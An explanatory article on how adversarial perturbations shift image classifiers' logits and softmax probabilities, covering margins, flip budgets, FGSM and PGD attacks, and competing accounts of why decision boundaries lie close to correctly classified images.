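# How adversarial perturbations change a classifier's output probabilities, and why correctly classified images flip

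## Logits, class probabilities and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and computes a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". The class with the highest score is the prediction. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels, computed to make the prediction wrong and often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers usually report the damage as a drop in accuracy, which depends only on which class scores highest. The scores also show how far ahead that class was and how much they had to change before another class could win.

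In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015), GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. GoogLeNet is a neural network that sorts ImageNet photos into 1,000 classes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then added a faint speckled pattern that changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's input scale is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The network's top class for the pattern alone was "nematode", at 8.2%, so the pattern is not a hidden picture of a gibbon.

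The classifier was far more confident in the wrong answer than it had been in the right one. For each image, the figure gives the probability of only the top class out of 1,000, so it doesn't show how the rest of the output changed.

### From pixels to probabilities

A digital image reaches the classifier as a long list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the much-studied CIFAR-10 collection, has three colour values per pixel and so makes a list of 3,072. The network forms weighted sums of these numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and repeats this over many layers. The last layer puts out one number per class, the logit of that class, which can be any real number. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $i$ is

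$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the model's confidence, which some papers call the maximum softmax probability.

All the probabilities share the same denominator, so it cancels when one divides two of them:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{z_i - z_j}$$

The ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. A class whose logit is 1 higher is about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and a class whose logit is 5 higher is about 148 times as probable.

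In the panda figure, the other 999 classes shared 42.3% of the probability before the perturbation, so the panda logit exceeded every other logit by at least ln(57.7/42.3), or 0.31. Afterwards "panda" had at most 0.7%, so the gibbon logit exceeded the panda logit by at least ln(99.3/0.7), or 4.95. The difference between the two logits therefore changed by more than 5.2. Even the full list of 1,000 probabilities would not show whether the panda logit fell or the gibbon logit rose, because adding the same constant $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, which cancels when the exponentials are divided by their sum.

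Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant does change the probabilities. It raises each ratio $p_i/p_j$ to a power, which stretches or shrinks the leads but keeps the classes in the same order. A made-up classifier with three classes shows both effects:

| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | What happened to them | Probabilities (cat, dog, fox) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | original | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 12, 11, 10 | 10 added to each | 67%, 24%, 9% |
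| 4, 2, 0 | each doubled | 87%, 12%, 2% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | each halved | 51%, 31%, 19% |

The prediction is "cat" in every row, yet the confidence runs from 51% to 87%.

Practitioners use this freedom when they divide all the logits by a positive number, the temperature, before the softmax. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes how the probabilities approach a uniform spread over the classes as the temperature rises, and concentrate on the top class as it falls towards zero. It also proves that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a prediction. Someone who has only the probabilities can get the same result by using their logarithms in place of the logits. In the panda example, a different temperature would have changed the 57.7% and 99.3% figures, but the perturbation would still have changed the predicted class. A confidence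 figure alone is therefore poor evidence of how hard it is to flip an image, meaning to change its predicted class with a perturbation.

Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, can justify choosing one temperature over another. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The paper measures miscalibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, with more weight given to bins that hold more predictions. In the paper's tests, a 110-layer network's average confidence was much higher than its accuracy, while the two were about equal for a small network of an older design.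 Fitting a single temperature on held-out labelled data corrected the calibration of most of the networks tested surprisingly well.

Those earlier networks were overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation image models are underconfident on images from the same distribution as their training data. Calibration is an average over images from some source, and an attacker can build images that the source would almost never produce. A model could therefore be perfectly calibrated on ordinary photographs and still label a perturbed photo of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

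### Margins and the decision boundary

Since only differences between logits affect the output, the natural measure of a win is a difference. The logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence*, write it as

$$\gamma(x) = z_{\hat y}(x) - \max_{j \neq \hat y} z_j(x)$$

where $x$ is the image and $\hat y$ is the predicted class. It is never negative, and computing it takes no knowledge of the right answer. The true-class margin does need the right answer, $y$:

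$$z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x)$$

The logit margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, discuss the negative of this margin as a loss for an attacker to maximise, called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner.

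The logit margin and the true-class margin are equal on a correctly classified image, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose the picture in the table is a cat, and an attack changes its logits for cat, dog and fox from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 2). Both margins start at 1. After the attack, the logit margin is still 1, because "dog" at 3 leads "fox" at 2, but the true-class margin has fallen to −2. Someone who recorded only the logit margin would therefore miss the change.

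Neither margin determines the confidence. With 1,000 classes and a logit margin of 1, the confidence can be as high as 73%, if the classes outside the top two have negligible total probability, or as low as 0.3%, if the other 999 classes all have logits exactly 1 below the top class's.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie. The logit margin is zero there. The true-class margin is also zero if the correct class is one of those that tie, but it is negative if only wrong classes tie for first place. Because the tied classes have equal probabilities, confidence on the boundary cannot exceed 50%. The logits of a network like GoogLeNet vary continuously with the pixels, so the panda image must cross the boundary if the speckled pattern is added gradually. Confidence must therefore drop from 57.7% to 50% or less before it rises to 99.3%.

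An image's input margin is its distance from the decision boundary in pixel space, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that flips its classification. This distance depends on how size is measured, so the measure has to be stated. The logit margin is in units of the model's own scores, so doubling all the logits doubles the logit margin but leaves the input margin unchanged.

### Perturbations within a budget

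Croce and Hein give the usual formal definition of the attack. The attacker starts with an image $x$ that the model classifies correctly and looks for an image $x'$ whose highest-scoring class is wrong. The distance between the two images must be at most ε, the perturbation budget, and every pixel value in $x'$ must be between 0 and 1.

The distance is normally the $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ norm of the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

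A common $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts these values on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each value move by up to 8 steps in either direction. For example, a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values cannot go below 0. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image may move at once. If each one moves by the full 8 steps, the change has an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.031 but an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74, so a budget must specify its norm.

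The budget is meant to keep changes small enough that nobody would name the picture differently, but it is only a rough way to ensure this. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm throughout but calls fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for research.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong class that the attacker picked beforehand. This is harder because that class must score higher than all the others, not just the correct one. The panda attack was untargeted. Goodfellow and his co-authors computed the perturbation from the correct label, using a single-step method they named the fast gradient sign method, and did not choose "gibbon" as a target.

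Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and first reported them for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest $\ell_2$ change to an image that would produce a chosen label, and some of their altered photographs, of quite different things, were all classified as "ostrich". By then, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013) had used gradients to fool support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and small neural networks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. In one example, they altered a handwritten 3 so that a classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s labelled it a 7. Because a small shift in the decision threshold can easily catch a sample that barely crosses the boundary, they designed their attack to continue past the boundary towards a confident error.

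The standard attack today is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry and his colleagues popularised. It starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. Every value moves one small step in its direction, say 2/255. Any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, goes back to the nearest allowed value (this is the "projection"), and the cycle repeats, often for between 20 and 100 steps. In symbols, with step size α and with Π for the projection,

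$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Croce and Hein write the gradient of the cross-entropy as a weighted sum of the logits' gradients. The correct class's logit has weight $-(1 - p_y)$, and each other logit $z_i$ has weight $p_i$. A step along this gradient therefore tends to lower the correct logit and raise the others, with the largest of the positive weights on the most probable wrong class.

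### Accuracy with and without an attack

Top-1 accuracy is the share of inputs whose highest-scoring class is the correct one. Robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack anyone has tried within a stated budget. An attack can fail on an image even when a successful perturbation exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack can lower. PGD sometimes misses perturbations that other methods find, so Croce and Hein put together AutoAttack, a fixed set of four different attacks.

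*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports a network that classifies 87.37% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 60.46% after PGD with 100 steps under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points even though the network had undergone adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images perturbed to raise its own loss. A misclassified image lowers accuracy by the same amount whether its true-class margin ended at −0.01 or −10.

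## How many tiny pixel changes add up to a different class

An attack succeeds when it pushes the true-class margin below zero. The attack can change each pixel value only slightly, but even a small image has thousands of values, and the effects of these changes on the margin add up. This total effect is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues started from that case and argued that neural networks are close enough to linear to fail in the same way.

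### The flip budget of a linear score

Take a linear classifier with two classes. Subtracting the wrong class's logit from the correct class's logit gives the true-class margin, which is itself a weighted sum of the $n$ pixel values plus a constant:

$$m(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n + b$$

Raising the value $x_i$ by a small amount changes the margin by $w_i$ times that amount, so the list of weights $w$ is the gradient of the margin. An attacker who adds $\delta_i$ to each value changes the margin by $w_1\delta_1 + \dots + w_n\delta_n$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker can set each $\delta_i$ separately to anything between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The most damaging choice is $-\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and $+\varepsilon$ where it is negative. Each value then lowers the margin by $\varepsilon |w_i|$, and the whole change lowers it by

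$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|) = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Here $\lVert w \rVert_1$, the $\ell_1$ norm, stands for the sum of the absolute weights. The margin reaches zero when the budget equals

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{m(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_1}$$

This flip budget is the image's input margin in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The numerator is the correct class's lead, and the denominator is the rate at which an attacker can shrink that lead as the budget grows. If the budget limits the $\ell_2$ norm instead, the attacker's best change is a multiple of $-w$, and the smallest change that flips the class has length $m(x)/\lVert w \rVert_2$, where $\lVert w \rVert_2$ is the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights.

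With more than two classes, the correct class has a separate lead over each wrong class, and each lead has its own gradient. The flip budget is the smallest ratio of a lead to the $\ell_1$ norm of its gradient, and the class with the smallest ratio may not be the runner-up. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 1 and "fox" by 2, and the gradients of the two leads have $\ell_1$ norms of 20 and 100. Flipping the image to "dog" takes a budget of 1/20, or 0.05, while flipping it to "fox" takes 2/100, or 0.02.

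*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) proves the $\ell_2$ version of this rule for linear models, and likens the lead to a distance and the norm of its gradient to a speed. Its attack ranks the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes by this ratio and targets the best nine, whereas AutoAttack targets the nine with the highest logits. On one ImageNet photo that AutoAttack failed to flip, the attack succeeded by targeting a class whose logit ranked 52nd. Such cases are rare, and for one network, choosing targets this way lowered robust accuracy only from 59.90% to 59.84%. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) reports that the runner-up was the first class to overtake the leader in more than 95% of successful single-step attacks with budgets below 50/255.

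### A worked example with 3,072 pixel values

Suppose a two-class linear model takes the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight in its margin is either 0.05 or −0.05. The $\ell_1$ norm of the weights is then 3,072 × 0.05, or 153.6. With two classes, the softmax gives the true class a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, so an image with a clean margin of 4 has a true-class probability of 98.2%. This example assumes that every pixel value is far enough from 0 and 1 to stay in range when perturbed.

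| Budget | True-class margin after the worst change | True-class probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 98.2% |
| 4/255 | 1.59 | 83% |
| 8/255 | −0.82 | 31% |
| 16/255 | −5.64 | 0.4% |

The predicted class flips when each value changes by 4/153.6 = 0.026, or about 6.6/255. If each value changes by 8/255, it lowers the margin by only 0.0016, but the reductions across all 3,072 values add up to 4.8, which exceeds the original margin of 4.

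A standard ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a 32 by 32 color image. If the weights kept their size, the change to each value needed to flip the class would shrink by the same factor, to about a seventh of one step of an 8-bit image. But designers usually give networks with more inputs smaller starting weights. According to *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), before training, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient in many standard architectures grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. The norm would then be about seven times as large for the bigger image. Researchers still disagree about why the gradients of trained networks are so large.

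### Why random changes mostly cancel

If the attacker moved every value by 8/255 but chose up or down by tossing a coin, some changes would lower the margin and others would raise it. Among 3,072 changes, the numbers in each group would typically differ by about 55, the square root of 3,072, and the rest would cancel out. The margin would typically move by 55 × 0.0016, or about 0.09, and would be as likely to rise as to fall. That would leave the true-class probability between about 98.0% and 98.4%.

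The general rule follows from the fact that the variances of independent random terms add. A random-sign change of size $\varepsilon$ moves the margin by zero on average, with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_2$. The worst change moves it by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, so the worst case exceeds the typical random case by a factor of

$$\frac{\lVert w \rVert_1}{\lVert w \rVert_2} \le \sqrt{n}$$

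The two sides are equal when all the weights have the same size, as in the example, where the factor is 55. Uneven weights make the factor smaller, and weights drawn from a bell curve would give about 44. For a random change to have a standard deviation of 4, the image's whole margin, each value would have to move by 1.44, more than the full range from black to white.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this cancellation to explain why training on noisy images gives so little protection. They trained a network on handwritten digits with a random $\pm\varepsilon$ added to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of attacked test digits, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise.

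Trained networks are more sensitive to worst-case changes than to random ones, though the gap is smaller than a linear model would predict. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained small convolutional networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. A gradient-based attack flipped about 90% of the test images. For each of those images, they tried 2,000 random perturbations, with lengths up to a set multiple of the successful attack's $\ell_2$ length. At least one of the 2,000 flipped 0.17% of the images when the limit was twice the attack's length, 2.6% at five times and 41% at ten times. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, was harder to flip at random on the larger ImageNet images. The attack flipped 94.2% of them, but random perturbations up to ten times as long flipped only 2.5% of those.

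The 41% is far more than a flat decision boundary would produce. In 3,072 dimensions, a random change ten times as long as the shortest flip typically covers only 10/55, or 18%, of the distance to a flat boundary. Crossing it would take a draw 5.5 standard deviations from the mean, which 2,000 tries would produce for about one image in 33,000. Either the real boundaries also bend towards the images in other directions, or the attack often failed to find the shortest flip. Either way, a classifier that has passed thousands of random tests can still be flipped by a change no more than a tenth as long as those tested.

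### The fast gradient sign method

To attack the linear model, one needs only the sign of each weight. A neural network has no single list of weights linking pixels to logits, but at any given image it has a gradient, which one backward pass through the network computes. The fast gradient sign method treats the signs of that gradient as if they were the signs of a linear model's weights:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

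The plus sign appears because the attacker wants the loss $L$ to rise. In the two-class linear model, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\, w$$

where $p_y$ is the true-class probability. The factor $1 - p_y$ is always positive, so the signs are exactly opposite to those of $w$, and the formula produces the worst change derived above. PGD repeats this step on a smaller scale.

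Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the exact case on a logistic regression model, a two-class linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. This budget is about 64 steps of an 8-bit image, far more than the usual 8 for colour photographs, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them.

With three or more classes, the method is no longer exact, even for a linear model. The cross-entropy gradient combines all the wrong classes, so its signs may not be the best ones for raising any particular wrong class's score above the correct class's.

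For a neural network the method is a first-order estimate, because the gradient itself changes as the pixels move. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) writes the change in the logits as

$$z(x + \delta) - z(x) = J\delta + O(\varepsilon^2)$$

Each entry of the Jacobian $J$ is the slope of one logit with respect to one pixel value, with a row for each logit and a column for each pixel value. The last term is an error that shrinks with the square of the budget, so halving a small enough budget cuts the error to about a quarter. The flip budget also becomes an estimate, with the gradient of the margin at the clean image replacing $w$.

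Cubuk and colleagues tested an estimate of this kind on every test image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They divided the difference between logits by its rate of change to predict how large a perturbation would flip each image, then compared the prediction with the actual size under an $\ell_2$ version of the attack. The two agreed closely for images that flipped easily and less well for images that needed larger changes. They also attacked undefended and adversarially trained ImageNet networks with the fast gradient sign method. Changing each pixel by at most 0.2/255, a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, lowered accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points in every network they studied.

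### Why high clean confidence does not protect

Confidence depends on the margin alone in a two-class model, but the flip budget also depends on how steeply the margin changes with the pixels. Three made-up linear models with 3,072 inputs show how little one number reveals about the other:

| Clean margin | Size of each weight | Clean confidence | Flip budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 66/255 |
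| 4 | 0.05 | 98.2% | 6.6/255 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 99.995% | 1.7/255 |

A larger margin makes a prediction harder to flip if the gradient stays the same. The most confident model's predictions can still be the easiest to flip if its gradient is also large enough. How closely margin and gradient size rise together in trained networks has to be measured.

Measuring how a small perturbation changes the probability is also misleading, because the softmax is nearly flat when one class has almost all the probability. In the worked example, the first step of 1/255 lowers the true-class probability from 98.2% to 96.8%, while the seventh lowers it from 60% to 45%, even though each step reduces the margin by 0.60. A straight-line extrapolation from the probability's slope at the clean image predicts 90% at a budget of 8/255, but the actual probability is 31%.

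The same flatness appears in the loss gradient as the factor $1 - p_y$, which is only 0.018 when the true-class probability is 98.2%. This factor shrinks every component of the gradient equally without changing their signs. An attack that uses only the signs therefore takes a step of the same size however confident the model is, unless the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

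### The early evidence from neural networks

Goodfellow and colleagues were the first to test the linear account on neural networks. They mostly used maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning its logits change linearly with the input until a different sum becomes the largest and the slope changes.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plotted all ten logits for a handwritten 4 as the image was moved by varying amounts in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method. The lines were straight over long stretches. Once a wrong class had the highest logit, it stayed highest over a wide, continuous range of perturbation sizes, whereas some earlier explanations had described wrong answers as lying in tiny isolated pockets. The logits also grew more extreme the further the image moved. The plot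 covered one image and one network, so it illustrates the linear account but doesn't establish how common such straight lines are.

They also recorded how confident the models were in their mistakes:

| Model and images | Budget | Error under attack | Average confidence in the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
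| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial-basis network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The shallow softmax classifier is linear up to its logits, and one gradient step made it misclassify nearly every digit. The deeper maxout network misclassified slightly fewer digits but assigned higher probabilities to its wrong answers. The CIFAR-10 perturbation budget is not comparable with the others, because the researchers had rescaled those images.

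A radial-basis network scores an image by its closeness to a stored centre for each class, so its scores fade in every direction away from the centres. It still misclassified many perturbed images, but its average confidence fell from 60.6% on clean images to 1.2% on the images that fooled it. An ordinary softmax over ten classes always gives at least one class a probability of 10% or more, so this network's outputs could evidently be low for all ten digits at once. This supports the idea that linear behaviour produces the confident mistakes, since a model without it made mistakes with low confidence. However, radial-basis networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that the researchers tried to train had high error even on their training images.

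Goodfellow and colleagues also took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence for linearity. That inference is weaker, because a single step can work whenever the signs of the gradient give a useful direction, even if the logits do not change linearly.

### How straight the path to the boundary is

*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) later showed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are not linear across all inputs. If they were, a network's response to the perturbation alone would match the change that the perturbation causes when added to a photograph, but the paper reports no relation between the two. Assuming linearity only near each image gave much smaller errors.

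Even near an image, the network is not strictly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an exact method for finding every point where a line crosses from one linear piece of a piecewise-linear network to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to the line between an image and its fast gradient sign copy, and found that the line crossed many pieces. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as a random direction over the same distance. The gradients along the way differed from the gradient at the clean image by more than 250% on average. They concluded that the assumption behind the linear account is false.

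The result refutes the claim that an image and its adversarial copy share one linear piece. It is weaker evidence about how large a perturbation must be to flip the class, because a gradient's thousands of components can change a great deal while the slope along one particular line changes much less.

Logits can change almost linearly along an attack path even as the gradient changes. Melamed and colleagues divided attack paths into 100 steps for two networks built to resist attacks, with perturbation limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The gradient moved further from its starting value along these paths than along random directions, but in the plotted examples the logits closely followed the straight lines predicted from the clean image. The lines were less straight for an image that AutoAttack had failed to flip.

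Vision transformers split an image into patches and compare them using an operation called attention. Attention multiplies the input by itself, so its output includes terms that grow with the square of a pixel change. In *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) moved ImageNet images in 50 equal steps along the fast gradient sign direction and tracked the features in the layer before the logits. In two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, the features moved in a nearly straight line. In the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, the features turned sharply during the early steps for some images, and a ten-step attack failed more often on those images.

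Because the path curves, an attack that starts at the clean image can miss a boundary. When Kim and colleagues moved the image by a random jump before computing the gradient, the path became nearly straight and a shorter step reached the boundary. The jump was large, about 13/255 for Swin-T, so the experiment does not show a flip within the usual budget of 8/255. The path curved in the same way for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows a smoother activation function and a normalisation method from transformers, so attention is not the only source of curvature.

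*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements so far, comparing how the features actually move with what the Jacobian at the clean image predicts. It measures perturbations in grey levels, where one grey level is a root-mean-square change of 1/255 per pixel value. In seven convolutional and transformer networks, the response to perturbations in random directions departed from the prediction by 10% at a median size of between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels. In each network's most sensitive direction, the departure came at even smaller perturbations. By about one grey level, the features had typically moved less than a fifth of the predicted distance.

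This also affects how to interpret the straight paths in ResNet-50. Each of Kim and colleagues' 50 steps was about a quarter of a grey level, whereas Szymkowiak and colleagues put ResNet-50's median departure in random directions at 0.15. The features can move in a steady direction from one step to the next without following the gradient at the clean image.

An attack depends on whether the gradient correctly predicts the direction of the score change and how far off the predicted size is. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured both with ODIN, a method for spotting unfamiliar images that shifts every pixel value up or down by 0.357 grey levels, depending on the sign of a gradient. Across four ImageNet classifiers, ODIN's score changed in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size.

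DeepFool is an attack that calculates the nearest boundary as if the classifier were linear and steps 2% beyond it. If the linear prediction held, the first step would flip every image. In tests, it flipped between 8.5% and 39.4% of images, depending on the classifier, although the difference between the two classes' scores typically moved by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. DeepFool then recalculates and steps again. The median number of steps was one where the first step stayed within the linear range, and three or four where it was more than ten times as long as that range. The linear estimate of the change needed to flip an image is therefore usually too small for these networks, but an attacker can correct it with a few more gradient calculations.

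Adversarial training seems to make networks more linear by some measures and not by others. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures the largest gap within the budget between the real loss and its straight-line prediction:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \left| L(x + \delta) - L(x) - \delta^{\top} \nabla_x L(x) \right|$$

By this measure, the loss became more linear as the researchers used more PGD steps to make the training images. Sotoudeh and Thakur likewise found up to five times fewer linear pieces in robustly trained networks. But $\gamma$ is an absolute gap, so it can shrink simply because the loss changes less overall.

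Szymkowiak and colleagues measured the departure relative to the prediction, which separates the two effects. In ResNet-50 networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, the linear range stayed at 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels at every training budget, while the mean squared slope fell by a factor of about 1,700. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks with budgets up to 4/255 made the range two to three times as long, but still less than one grey level. Because the slope is in the denominator of the flip budget, a gentler slope can make an image harder to flip even if the path to the boundary is no straighter.

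## Why the decision boundary lies so close to correctly classified images

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why training makes the flip budget so small, which the budget's formula does not explain. They differ partly in whether they imply that the output flips because the wrong class gains evidence or merely because the correct class loses it.

The ratio between the probabilities of two wrong classes can show whether an attack did more than lower the correct class's logit. A single logit can't show this, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose an attack lowers only the cat logit in the made-up classifier with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox. The probability of "dog" rises from 24%, because the probabilities must sum to one, but it can never pass 73%, because "dog" stays 2.7 times as probable as "fox". Any higher figure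 means that "dog" has gained on "fox" too. By the same reasoning, lowering only the "panda" logit could have produced 99.3% for "gibbon" only if "gibbon" had started with at least 42.0%, leaving 0.3% for the other 998 classes. That starting split is very unlikely, so the gibbon class almost certainly gained evidence.

### Excess linearity and the tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that linear behaviour in a space with many inputs is enough to cause adversarial examples. They pointed out that adding inputs increases the clean score as well as the change an attacker can make to it. To test this, they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gave 51 times as many inputs, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Making the classifiers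 get 99% of the test digits wrong took an $\ell_2$ change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

The enlarged images contained no new information, though. Interpolation makes each new pixel resemble its neighbours, so the correct class's lead was bound to grow in proportion to the number of pixels. When the pixels' contributions to the lead partly cancel, the lead grows more slowly than the attacker's total effect, and extra inputs shrink the flip budget. The experiment shows that high dimension alone doesn't bring the decision boundary close to an image, but dimension can still contribute.

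Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An image reaches the boundary when its right half is turned grey, and a person would also place that image halfway between the classes.

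Their alternative explanation starts from the fact that images vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which images hardly vary changes few classifications, but it can bring the boundary very close to all the images. In one of their examples, the data follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation in one direction, the narrow one, is a thousandth of that in the other. Turning the classifier's weight vector from 9° to 81° towards the narrow direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images. If the narrow direction is perpendicular to the line joining the two classes' average images, this also brings the boundary about six times closer to those averages.

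Overfitting can produce such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise and trained two more classifiers. One had regularisation, a penalty that discourages fitting every training image exactly, and its weights stayed within 3° of the line joining the class averages. The other, trained without regularisation, fitted all the training images, including the noise, and tilted by 87°. Faint, noise-like perturbations, much like those that fool GoogLeNet, then flipped its predictions. Tanay and Griffin suggested that adversarial examples for deep networks come from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

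One of their own results suggests that overfitting is not the whole cause. When they rescaled each pixel before training on the digits, the weights tilted by about 86°, yet the test error fell slightly, to 1.2%. A strongly tilted boundary can evidently still classify new images accurately.

A linear model's logits change at a steady rate as an image moves in a fixed direction, so moving it twice the distance to the boundary produces a margin of the same size in favor of the wrong class. The two-class example with 3,072 inputs started at 98.2% for the true class and flipped at a perturbation of 6.6/255. At 13.3/255, it would give 98.2% to the wrong class. One class's gain is the other's loss when there are only two, but with more classes each logit has its own slope, and an attack will usually raise the wrong class's logit while lowering the correct one's.

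### Linearity and the sum-to-one constraint

A softmax classifier has no "none of these" output, so any probability the correct class loses must go to other classes. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues tested the hypothesis that this constraint and linearity, which lets a wrong class's score keep rising, together produce confident errors.

Li and colleagues compared an ordinary softmax classifier, whose class probabilities must sum to 1, with one that gave each class an independent probability between 0 and 1. They attacked both with the fast gradient sign method. The classifier without the sum constraint was less confident under attack. Its accuracy fell more slowly at perturbation budgets below 0.1 but ended lower at larger ones. Li and colleagues explain this crossover by two phases. A weak attack mainly lowers the correct class's probability, and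 the constraint speeds this up because another class's probability must rise. A stronger attack then raises the wrong class's probability, and the constraint slows this down because another class's probability must fall.

Reducing linearity alone, by penalising large weights, clearly affected confidence, but the effect on accuracy was inconclusive. The researchers then removed both the constraint and the linear weights of the last layer. Accuracy under attack levelled off much higher than it did for the ordinary networks, and confidence kept falling as the attack grew stronger.

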